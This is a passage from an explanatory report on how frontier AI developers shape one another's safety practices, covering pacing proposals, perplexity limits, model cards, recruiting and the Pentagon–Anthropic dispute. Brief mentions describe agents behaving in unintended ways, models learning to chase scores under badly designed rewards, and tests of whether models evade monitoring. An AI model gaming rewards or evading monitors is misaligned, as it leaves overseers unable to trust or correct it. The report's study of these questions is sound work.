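The request was also far more modest. Amodei used "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make models safe and letting outside evaluators confirm that they were safe, and he said this did not mean halting training. None of the executives who endorsed the essay agreed to a particular rate of progress. OpenAI had paused training of GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks, but it did so after its own agents behaved in unintended ways, not because Amodei asked.

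The two cases differ in too many ways to isolate a cause. The size of the request is the best explanation for what rivals agreed to, because they accepted the easy step and stayed vague about the demanding ones. The Hugging Face attack probably did the most to make some answer necessary. President Trump called the whole thing a conspiracy, according to ChinaTalk's summary, but even he responded with an accord on outside auditors within weeks.

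### The contest over the yardstick

Developers can't coordinate the pace of frontier AI development without some way to measure it. On 17 September, five days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic proposed three measures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. By August, Claude was leading 26% of the research and development work that Anthropic measured, up from less than 1% in February, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. In one week of July, about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for research and development went to safety. Anthropic suggested that other labs publish comparable figures.

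OpenAI put forward a different measure two months later. On 22 November, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Perplexity measures how well these predictions fit text that the model did not see in training. If *p*₁ is the probability that the model gave to the actual first token, *p*₂ to the second, and so on for *N* tokens, then

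log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*, where *n* = *N*,

and perplexity is *e* raised to that number. Suppose a text has two tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. The log-perplexity is about 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, so on average the model was as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better. Researchers also call log-perplexity the model's loss.

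OpenAI's figure fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and to about 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. He proposed that developers agree on a first limit based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

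Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how smart AI may become relative to people. These limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The two companies were now competing over how to slow down. Amodei's second essay, published the same day, outlined a law to require risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and pacing of frontier AI development in general.

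By then people were asking Anthropic for its own perplexity figures. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, called on the company to publish them or explain why perplexity was a poor measure. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI argued that the figures could not be very commercially sensitive, since OpenAI had released its own. Microsoft had already followed OpenAI, reporting 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test data.

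Anthropic had recently been much more guarded. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Anthropic had also just gone public, and Mowshowitz thought securities law might keep it from releasing the figures until 14 December.

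Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), which published Anthropic's loss curve and argued that loss had serious drawbacks as a limit. This is unusually clear evidence of influence, because Anthropic released the same kind of data within two weeks of OpenAI's post and Kaplan said he was responding in kind.

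Kaplan mainly objects that loss covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. It doesn't cover reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for completing tasks well. Kaplan compared loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures for OpenAI's models.

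| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also warned that developers could manipulate the measure, and that a limit on pretraining might push them to rely more on reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. He would rather combine a capability score with tests of whether models can evade monitoring, a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research, and outside auditors. Kaplan still supports sharing loss data, as Faisal (2026) points out in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

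*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes one way to manipulate a perplexity limit. A developer could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite and it would look very weak. Auditors would catch this trick but might miss subtler ones, and OpenAI had not said who would judge. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal because they think the industry could improve a flawed standard over time.

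The choice of measure affects which developers a limit stops first. A perplexity limit most restricts the developer with the best pretraining and leaves room for one that relies on reinforcement learning. Such a limit may also make rivals depend on whoever owns the test. OpenAI reported its perplexity on its internal code, and Microsoft could compare directly only because it had access to OpenAI's test data.

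Measuring computing power favors yet another set of developers. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company had since June recommended a threshold one-tenth as high.

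There may be no neutral measure of AI ability, since Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no scale of it has equal steps the way the Celsius scale does. Imperfect measures can still influence opinion. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, thinks that METR's chart of the length of tasks AI can complete did much to create an impression of accelerating progress. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take a person 12 hours, but its margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours. The first organisation to publish a usable figure can therefore shape a debate before people agree on whether the figure is good.

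### Whether companies should set this agenda

Many critics object to AI companies proposing the rules for their own industry. They fear regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the rules that are supposed to restrain it. Karpf makes a version of this argument about Amodei, which has four premises:

1. Anthropic has a large financial interest in the rules.
2. Its proposals favour Anthropic.
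3. Voluntary monitoring fails without legal force behind it.
4. Governments can restrain AI companies without taking their proposals as the starting point.

Karpf concludes that the industry should not shape its own regulation, even if its leaders mean well.

Anthropic has a clear financial interest. Karpf observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's public share sale. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* adds that the shares rose about 7% on the morning when news of the second essay broke, though index funds also had to buy the stock that day. But an interested party can still make a good proposal, and many of the critics have interests too. Aidan Gomez, who called the leading companies "a cartel by any other name", runs the rival developer Cohere. Jensen Huang, who accused AI labs of stressing security problems to sell security products, runs Nvidia, which might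 sell fewer chips if AI development slowed.

The claim that the proposals favour Anthropic is partly right. Karpf says Amodei wants governments to require the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Any company that adopts a practice first is open to this charge, because it can only demonstrate what it already does. A more revealing test is whether a company also supports rules that would burden it more than its rivals. McCandlish said the lower computing threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. In his second essay, Amodei also opposed any federal law that would weaken companies' liability for harm.

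OpenAI faces a similar charge, that its executives may be proposing strict rules in public while paying for a campaign against them. Fortune (2026) reports that Calvin welcomed some of OpenAI's policy ideas from April, such as auditing and incident reporting. But Calvin also pointed to OpenAI executives' role in Leading the Future, a political action committee that lobbies for policies friendly to the AI industry.

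Karpf argues that monitoring needs legal force, comparing embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks. Banks admit these supervisors because the government requires it. Karpf thinks that evaluators without such backing would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop fraud at its client Enron, and that poorly paid evaluators would end up applying for jobs at Anthropic. Amodei agrees that the practice should become law, but the two disagree about whether to start with a voluntary version. Karnofsky observes that legislators find it easier to require what companies already do. This supports both positions, because voluntary steps can make a law easier to pass but can also limit it to what companies were willing to accept.

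Karpf argues that governments can act on their own, citing Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who said the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm. Amodei replies that liability is necessary but not enough. If he is right, new rules are still needed, and legislators will need technical knowledge that is mostly inside the companies. Legislators could get this knowledge without letting the companies choose the questions, but only if the legislators have enough experts of their own.

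The technology investor David Sacks raises a different objection, that companies that fear superintelligence can simply agree not to build it, and that demanding their preferred regulation as a condition will look like blackmail. The usual reply is that a company that stops alone only falls behind, while an agreement among rivals may break antitrust law. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) accepts that the companies could in theory slow down at any time, but says that competition and White House policy discourage this. Sacks's objection is strongest against a company that does nothing until a law passes. Altman partly agreed with him, writing that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. OpenAI and Anthropic have since reported delays to their training, though Tech Trenches points out that outsiders have only Anthropic's word for the dates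 of its delay.

Other critics think the companies ask for too little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that by racing to superintelligence Anthropic encourages rivals to race too, and that its idea of the "top" is still badly inadequate. On this view, the danger of letting companies set the agenda is that they leave questions out. The signatories of the 2023 letter asked whether developers should stop, at least for a while. In November 2026 Amodei called stopping or pausing development infeasible and undesirable, and his proposals and OpenAI's are mostly about how fast to go and how to measure it.

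## Imitation: why developers copy one another's safety practices

A developer that has to answer publicly for a danger can design its own safeguard or copy a rival's, which is quicker and easier to defend. Strictly, imitation means adopting a practice because others have it, without independently confirming that it works. Developers also copy one another for other reasons, and the reason affects what they copy and probably how long they keep it.

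### Four reasons to adopt what a rival has adopted

Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) ask why so many governments privatised state companies, opened their economies and held free elections in the late twentieth century. In *Introduction*, the opening article of a collection on the spread of liberal policies, they distinguish four ways one country's choice can affect another's: learning, emulation, competition and coercion.

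All four mechanisms could operate among AI developers. Suppose one developer hires outsiders to test each model before release, and a rival later does the same. The rival may have seen the testers catch a serious flaw and concluded that testing works, which is learning. It may not know whether testing works but see that respected companies and experts treat it as proper, which is emulation. It may be losing customers to the developer with tested models, which is competition. Or the company that rents it computers may refuse to renew the contract until the rival hires testers, which is coercion. *Policy Diffusion*, a later review, sets coercion apart from the other three because a coerced follower responds to enforcement rather than to another adopter's choice.

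Two decades earlier, in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell (1983) had listed just three pressures that make organisations in the same field similar, a process they called institutional isomorphism. Coercive pressure comes from the state and from other organisations that a company depends on. Mimetic pressure arises when managers are uncertain what to do and copy organisations that seem successful. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members carry shared ideas of good practice from one employer to the next.

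Coercive pressure corresponds to coercion. Emulation covers mimetic and normative pressure, since a company may copy admired peers or follow what its own professionals consider proper. Learning overlaps with mimetic pressure when a company looks at a few prominent successes instead of weighing all the evidence. Competition has no counterpart among the three pressures, because DiMaggio and Powell argued that the state and the professions had replaced the market as the main forces making organisations alike.

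Each reason should leave different traces. Simmons and colleagues propose tests for countries, and a version for AI developers might look like this:

| Reason | Who adopts early | How closely followers copy the text | Whether followers wait for evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Developers that can see the first mover's results | They keep what worked and change the rest | Yes, and adoption speeds up after a visible success |
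| Emulation | Developers whose staff share a profession or social circle with the first mover's | Closely, including names and headings | No |
| Competition | Direct rivals for the same customers or recruits | Mainly the parts that customers or recruits can see | Only for signs that the first mover is gaining business |
| Coercion | Developers that depend most on the powerful party | They match that party's wording and add little | No, they act when the deadline or threat arrives |

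With enough cases, researchers can separate the reasons statistically. Simmons and colleagues describe a study of treaties that protect foreign investors. Developing countries were much more likely to sign one if their main competitors for trade and investment had done so, which points to competition. More countries signed in years when the treaties were most strongly associated with foreign investment, which suggests learning. Countries that drew on the International Monetary Fund's resources signed more often, perhaps under pressure. Sharing a language or a colonial history made no difference, which counts against emulation.

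There are too few frontier developers for statistics like these, so the evidence has to come from the details of individual cases. Learning is also harder in AI safety than in economic policy. A government can see within a few years whether investment has risen, but when no accident happens, a developer can't easily tell whether its safety practices prevented one. DiMaggio and Powell would expect companies facing this uncertainty to copy their competitors.

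Even followers who think they are learning may be selective about the evidence. In a study that Simmons and colleagues also describe, Chang Kil Lee and David Strang examined cuts to public employment in rich countries. Governments responded strongly to signs that the cuts helped the economy, but heavily discounted signs that larger public sectors were good for growth. Influential economists had already defined cuts as the solution. Simmons and colleagues concede that this limited kind of learning is hard to tell apart from emulation.

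### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) called this an experiment in responsible disclosure. The company feared that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others or flood social media with abuse.

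OpenAI then released GPT-2 in four stages. It published a version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November. Between stages, its staff watched online forums for signs of misuse, and four partner institutions studied questions such as how well people could recognise the model's text. Their findings on the smaller versions informed decisions about the larger ones.

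OpenAI hoped to set an example by holding GPT-2 back. In its announcement, which the course provider fast.ai quoted in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), OpenAI admitted that the decision might be wrong but said that AI researchers would eventually have to deal with publication norms. By November other groups had released larger models, which removed much of the reason for withholding GPT-2. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to give other developers "a test case of a full staged release process".

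Several groups did something similar. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI released their model GROVER in increments. The start-up Hugging Face held back some of its internal models. AI21, another start-up, pointed out that its demonstration used a model no larger than those already public. Salesforce released its CTRL model with an analysis of the social effects of such systems, but CTRL had about 1.6 billion parameters, slightly more than the version of GPT-2 that OpenAI was still withholding.

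Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish a copy of GPT-2 but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Two students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did publish a similar model in August 2019, partly to show that it could be done.

These followers can't have been learning from success, because nobody yet knew whether staged release prevented any harm. Emulation fits better, since most of them belonged to the same research community as OpenAI's staff, and both Leahy and the GROVER team had discussed their decisions or findings with other researchers. But the account comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in finding followers. OpenAI also wasn't the only influence. Salesforce was trying out a review process based on work by the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and researchers together, though OpenAI had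 contributed to that work.

Staged release also conflicted with an older norm of publishing language models in full. EFF, an American digital-rights group, pointed out that researchers normally did so, as Google had with BERT only months earlier. It argued that a respected laboratory's unilateral decision to withhold a model put this openness at risk. Researchers who refused to copy OpenAI could therefore say that they were obeying the older norm.

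The practice didn't last in its original form, partly because others could build the same thing. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that withholding GPT-2 was not a lasting strategy, since motivated people could reproduce it from what OpenAI had already published. OpenAI also had little idea what other laboratories were doing, and mostly failed to find out how far attempts to copy the model had got. A developer in this position can't tell whether withholding a model will delay the spread of similar ones by a week or a year.

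The experiment's results were also ambiguous. Through its monitoring, OpenAI found people discussing misuse, but most had little technical skill, and it found no significant attempts to carry out their plans. The delay may have given people time to prepare, or the model may never have been very dangerous. Governments and skilled criminals could also have been using it undetected.

Developers then found another way to control access. Starting with GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI sold access to its most capable language models through its own servers and did not publish their weights. This let it cut off abusive users, which a developer can't do once people have downloaded a model. When OpenAI again released large language models with public weights, in August 2025, it published both model sizes on the same day.

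The idea of widening access gradually survived. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes staged release as a tactic that some researchers still recommended, though it had no standard timetable. Stability AI tried a version of it in 2022 by offering its image generator Stable Diffusion on a hosted service before publishing the weights, but someone leaked them 12 days later.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access, partly so that auditors wouldn't fear losing access after an unflattering finding. OpenAI's agreement with its GPT-2 partners shows why auditors might worry. Partners had to send OpenAI their manuscripts 30 days before submitting them and get its written approval to publish, although OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds.

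### From model cards to system cards

Published model reports have lasted much longer. They began in 2018, when *Model Cards for Model Reporting* proposed that every released model should come with a "model card", a one- or two-page document describing what the model was for and how well it worked. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, presented the idea at a conference in January 2019.

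The template by Mitchell and colleagues had nine sections, including intended uses, evaluation data, training data and ethical considerations. They also wrote two example cards, for a model that detects smiles and a model that detects toxic comments. The template's central feature was a breakdown of results by characteristics such as age, sex and skin type, and by combinations of them. A single accuracy figure can hide a model's failures on particular groups. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and later research showed that such systems made more errors with darker-skinned women.

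Mitchell and colleagues hoped that others would follow their example, and they suggested that companies would benefit from helping customers compare models. They provided a worked example but no trial showing that model cards changed how people used models. OpenAI had written a card for GPT-2 by the beginning of November 2019, nine months after the conference. Such quick adoption without results to go on fits emulation within a shared profession.

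The report then grew to cover what surrounds a model, such as content filters, internet access and the product in which people use it, because these also affect the model's risks. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising this wider approach to disclosure, which became known as the system card. OpenAI published a 60-page system card with GPT-4 in March 2023. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published in May 2025, ran to about 120 pages and covered tests for help with weapons and for deceptive behaviour.

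Developers copied the model card's name and the habit of publishing one at release more faithfully than its contents. Breakdowns of results by demographic group, which were central to the 2019 template, became a small part of most reports. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size or training data, citing competition and safety. Mitchell and colleagues had left room for this by letting developers give minimal information about training data when they could not provide more.

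In 2025, three developers departed from the practice of publishing a model or system card at release. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March but published its model card only on 16 April. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July and published a card about six weeks later.

These lapses are also some of the best evidence that a norm existed. Researchers at rival companies, including Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic, publicly criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a report. OpenAI claimed an exception for GPT-4.1 rather than arguing that reports were unnecessary. Google and xAI published late, which suggests they accepted the expectation or found the criticism uncomfortable. But none of the three held back its model until a report was ready.

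The law has since made part of this norm mandatory. California's SB 53 also requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model. Large developers must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They can do all this in a system card. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to send the AI Office a report on each of their most capable models. As with safety frameworks, a report that the law requires is no longer good evidence of imitation.

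### Copying a template before anyone has tested it

The chief danger of imitation is that a whole industry can adopt a bad practice because each company takes the others' adoption as evidence that it works. Simmons and colleagues note that economists have found this herd behaviour even among rational decision makers, who may ignore their own knowledge and follow a few leaders.

A simple model shows how this happens. Suppose developers decide one after another whether to adopt a practice that is useless. At the start, they think it equally likely to be useful or useless. Each has run a private test that gives the right answer 70% of the time, and each can see what earlier developers decided but not their test results. A developer follows its own test when the result exactly cancels out the evidence from earlier decisions.

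The probability that the first two developers both get a misleading result is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and in that case both adopt. The third then has evidence of two favourable tests. Even if its own test is unfavourable, the favourable ones outnumber it, so it adopts too. The fourth learns nothing from the third's decision, so it is in the same position and also adopts, as does every later developer.

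The first two both get the right answer with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and then everyone rejects the practice. If they disagree, their decisions cancel out and the next pair starts afresh. The chance that the industry eventually settles on the useless practice is therefore

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) ≈ 0.155, or about 16%.

If thirteen developers published their test results and went with the majority, they would be wrong only about 6% of the time. The danger may be greater than in the model, because many developers copy a practice without testing it themselves, so thirteen adoptions might rest on one company's judgement.

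Model reports have a milder form of this problem. The original template was designed for models with narrow tasks, such as detecting smiles. *EvalCards* (2025) points out that the template has a section on ethical considerations but no dedicated structure for safety evaluations, which matter most for general-purpose models. A developer could therefore fill in every section without reporting whether its model helps people build weapons.

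Leading developers noticed the gap in the template and avoided it by writing longer reports, but these reports have no common structure. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) finds that documentation is scattered across white papers, blog posts and code repositories, and that some cards cover training data and test settings in detail while others are a few short paragraphs. Developers also often fail to update the documents when the models change, so a customer learns very little from hearing that a model has a card.

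Some omissions are harder to notice than a missing section. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks developers to disclose whether they tested the same version of the model that they released, and whether they left out any evaluations. Suppose a developer tests an early version in March, trains the model further and releases it in May. Its report may describe the March version accurately but still mislead readers about the version people use. If the first mover's report doesn't mention the difference, followers that copy its headings won't be prompted to disclose such differences in their own models.

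Safety frameworks carried the same risk, because developers copied the idea of capability thresholds before anyone had shown that tests could reliably detect when a model had crossed one.

If every developer had waited for a trial of model cards before publishing them, outsiders would have had far less information in the meantime, and researchers fewer reports to criticise. Copying an untested template is reasonable when mistakes are easy to correct, as they are with a report that a company rewrites for every model. It is riskier when the practice gives people confidence to do something they can't reverse, such as publishing a model's weights. Developers could reduce the risk by trying different versions of a practice and publishing what each one missed, but emulation discourages this because a company that departs from the usual form looks less respectable.

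### Why it matters who adopts

Companies learn much more from some companies' decisions than from others'. The sociologists Forrest Briscoe and Sean Safford showed this in *The Nixon-in-China Effect* (2008), a study of health benefits for employees' same-sex partners. The title refers to US president Richard Nixon, whose long record of anticommunism made it easier for him to visit communist China without seeming weak.

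The benefits were controversial when they first appeared. According to *Working It Out* (2004), no major American corporation offered them in 1990, but more than 200 of the Fortune 500 did by early 2004. Most adopters acted only after groups of lesbian, gay and bisexual employees pressed them to.

Briscoe and Safford tracked adoption of the benefits among Fortune 500 companies from 1990 to 2005. Adoption by companies known for resisting activists did more to persuade other companies than adoption by companies with a reputation for giving way to them. Executives elsewhere could attribute a sympathetic company's decision to activist pressure or the company's politics. They could not easily dismiss a resistant company's decision in this way, so it made the benefits look like an ordinary business practice.

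Press coverage at the time shows how much reputation mattered. A trade article, *Conservative IBM ups the ante in domestic partners benefits*, reported that experts saw the benefits spreading to more companies with a "conservative" image. It also included a sample enrolment form from the biotechnology company Immunex, so a hesitant personnel manager could find a respectable example and a form to copy in the same article.

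A developer's reputation should affect how much others infer from its choices, because adoption by a sceptical developer is stronger evidence that a safety practice is worthwhile than adoption by a cautious one. Suppose that a practice is equally likely to be worthwhile or not. A cautious developer, which adopts most safety practices, would adopt it with probability 0.9 if it were worthwhile and 0.8 if it weren't. A sceptical developer would adopt it with probability 0.3 if it were worthwhile and 0.05 if it weren't. An observer who knows only that the cautious developer adopted the practice should think it worthwhile with probability 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. If the observer knows only that the sceptical developer adopted it, the probability is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.05), or about 86%.

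Anthropic, the developer best known for caution, is like the sympathetic company in Briscoe and Safford's study. Rivals expect it to adopt safety practices and can attribute each new one to its beliefs or marketing. If the study's result holds for AI, Anthropic's adoption of a practice will do little by itself to convince sceptics, and Anthropic might gain more from persuading one reluctant rival than several sympathetic ones. A voluntary safety step by Nvidia, whose chief executive has accused AI labs of exaggerating security problems to sell products, would be harder to dismiss. Meta's safety framework of February 2025 might have convinced sceptics, but the deadline set at Seoul is enough to explain why Meta published it.

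Followers may also avoid naming the company they are copying. Insight Into Academia's *Same Sex Benefits Can Survive Even in Red States* reports on a study of same-sex benefits at American universities. Universities in conservative states adopted the benefits later, and often justified them by business needs or the example of respected local corporations. Early adopters in progressive states more often cited other universities. DeepSeek may have made a similar choice when it referred to an international discussion of frontier safety without naming any American rival. Counting only acknowledged imitation will therefore miss some of it, especially among reluctant adopters.

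The comparison with employee benefits has limits. Executives could learn what the benefits cost from any company that offered them, while AI developers keep much of the cost and effect of their safety practices secret. There are also only a few leading developers, so a single unusual decision matters more.

Anthropic's example can still do more than a reluctant company's to ease a rival's fear that a worthwhile practice will slow development too much. That fear is harder to defend if Anthropic follows the practice and stays at the frontier. Briscoe and Safford (2018), in *Movement-Led Institutional Change*, found that as the practice they studied spread, executives' doubts about the benefits changed, and so did the people who could influence them, from activists to corporate leaders and middle managers. A cautious first mover may therefore be most useful to rivals that are already convinced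 of the danger and mainly worried about slowing down.

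## Competing on safety for recruits, customers and ratings

A developer that doubts whether a safety practice works may still adopt it if doing so helps the company hire people or sell its models. Amodei thinks this happens regularly in hiring. The account that Amodei published in November 2026 amounts to an argument with four premises:

1. A developer becomes known for a responsible practice, which Amodei calls X.
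2. Some recruits choose that developer over its rivals because of X.
3. These recruits tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason.
4. Those companies take up X so that they stop losing recruits.

If all four are true, a developer can spread a practice through hiring without convincing its rivals that the practice makes AI safer. Suppose one company gives outside testers a month with every new model. Three engineers turn down jobs at a rival and mention the month of testing. The rival's head of recruitment tells the chief executive, who then gives testers a month with the rival's next model.

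### Testing the recruiting argument

Independent experts who grade developers on safety repeatedly rank Anthropic first, which supports the first premise. The evidence for the other three comes mainly from Amodei. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and that many joined because of one of its responsible practices. He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, other companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail".

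This evidence has gaps. Amodei says what he asks recruits to do, but not how many do it. He doesn't name the companies or the practices, and a company can become interested in a practice without adopting it. He also has a strong stake in the argument, because he gives it as part of the reason for founding Anthropic. If careful conduct didn't spread, Anthropic would find it harder to justify building a technology that it considers dangerous.

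Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but worries that recruits may not be truthful. Anthropic looks for people who fit its culture, so a candidate who wants the job has a reason to praise X. Suppose ten people choose Anthropic over a rival because of X, and another thirty who make the same choice falsely give X as their reason because they think their new employer likes to hear it. The rival hears about X from forty people and overestimates its effect on hiring fourfold. Amodei makes his request after candidates accept, when they no longer need to impress an interviewer, but by then they may have already given X as their reason.

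The rival might adopt X anyway, so X could spread even if the second premise is mostly false. But a company that adopted X only to attract recruits would probably drop it once it noticed that hiring hadn't improved.

The argument also implies that competition for recruits should do more to spread visible safety practices than hidden ones, however important the hidden ones are. A recruit can mention a published safety framework or an outside testing programme, but knows little about how well a company protects its model weights.

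Hiring can also make rivals less careful. If the researchers who worry most about safety keep choosing Anthropic, other developers lose the employees most likely to argue for caution. This sorting seems far from complete, since employees of several leading companies signed the petition for a slower pace.

Departures give some independent support for the second premise. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reports that Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, quit Anthropic in early 2026 over concerns about AI's dangers, reportedly in part because of changes to the company's safety policy. Jacob Coxon resigned that September. Giving up a job is a bigger sacrifice than praising a new employer, so these resignations are better evidence that some researchers care how a developer behaves. But both people left Anthropic, the developer with the best reputation for safety,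 so the resignations are weak evidence about whether that reputation draws people away from rivals.

A better test would be to survey researchers anonymously before they choose between several job offers, asking which practices matter to them. Investigators could then check whether the companies those researchers turned down changed those practices.

### Whether a developer has to lead

Amodei concedes that leading the field speeds it up. Each new Anthropic model that attracts recruits also gives OpenAI and Google a reason to release their next models sooner.

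He adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works for a company that isn't in front, but less powerfully. Mowshowitz thinks this weakens the case for leading, because if Anthropic could influence its rivals from second place or joint first, it could avoid pushing them as hard to go faster.

Anthropic's response to OpenAI's perplexity figures suggests that a company in second place can still influence the leader. Anthropic was ahead in November 2026, but it answered OpenAI's post with training data of its own. That was a public argument, though, and a company might need to be nearer the front to win recruits. Anthropic's best position depends on how much influence it would lose by falling back and how much its rivals would then slow down, both of which are hard to measure.

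Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or a substantial part of its lead, to act on its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times events leave it little choice.

### A customer that wanted fewer limits

Amodei says that customers sometimes have the same effect as recruits. Some evidence suggests that business customers encourage openness. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their models. The companies that sell mainly to businesses (IBM, AI21 Labs, Writer and Amazon) were considerably more open than the others and took the top three places. A bank that builds a service on someone else's model probably wants to know more about it than a person who chats with it for free. But one company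 that sells to businesses declined to take part because it thought this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for such companies.

The US Defense Department used its position as a customer to push for weaker limits. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises Anthropic's account of the dispute. The department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers. In September 2025 it insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says that before the dispute became public, it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

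In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until the end of the week to accept new terms. If it refused, it could lose its military contracts or be designated a "supply chain risk", City AM reports. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause dangerous development that same week, but it attributed this to the pace of AI and the lack of federal regulation, not to the Pentagon's demands.

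Anthropic kept the two limits. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* explains that the government had historically reserved this label for foreign adversaries. The designation required military contractors to cut commercial ties with Anthropic and put a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million at risk.

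Any customer can refuse to buy, but ordering other companies to stop dealing with a supplier is a use of government power, so that part of the dispute was not influence by an actor without regulatory power. The 2025 negotiations are closer to ordinary commercial pressure, though Anthropic knew that this customer also had government powers.

The department had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which ruled differently. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled mostly for Anthropic. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that Lin considered the department free to choose its AI supplier but found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government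 can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the department can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work.

The case isn't over. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

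The reasoning in the September ruling could discourage other developers from building limits into their models. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". He thought the department could reasonably fear that a defence system running on Claude would fail to act when needed. A restriction that existed only on paper would have worried the department less, so if the ruling stands, a developer that wants military work has a reason to write limits into its policy without training its models to follow them.

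Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that contractors would now have to agree to the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label. She thought Congress had passed the law to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to punish an American company that was open about its safety restrictions.

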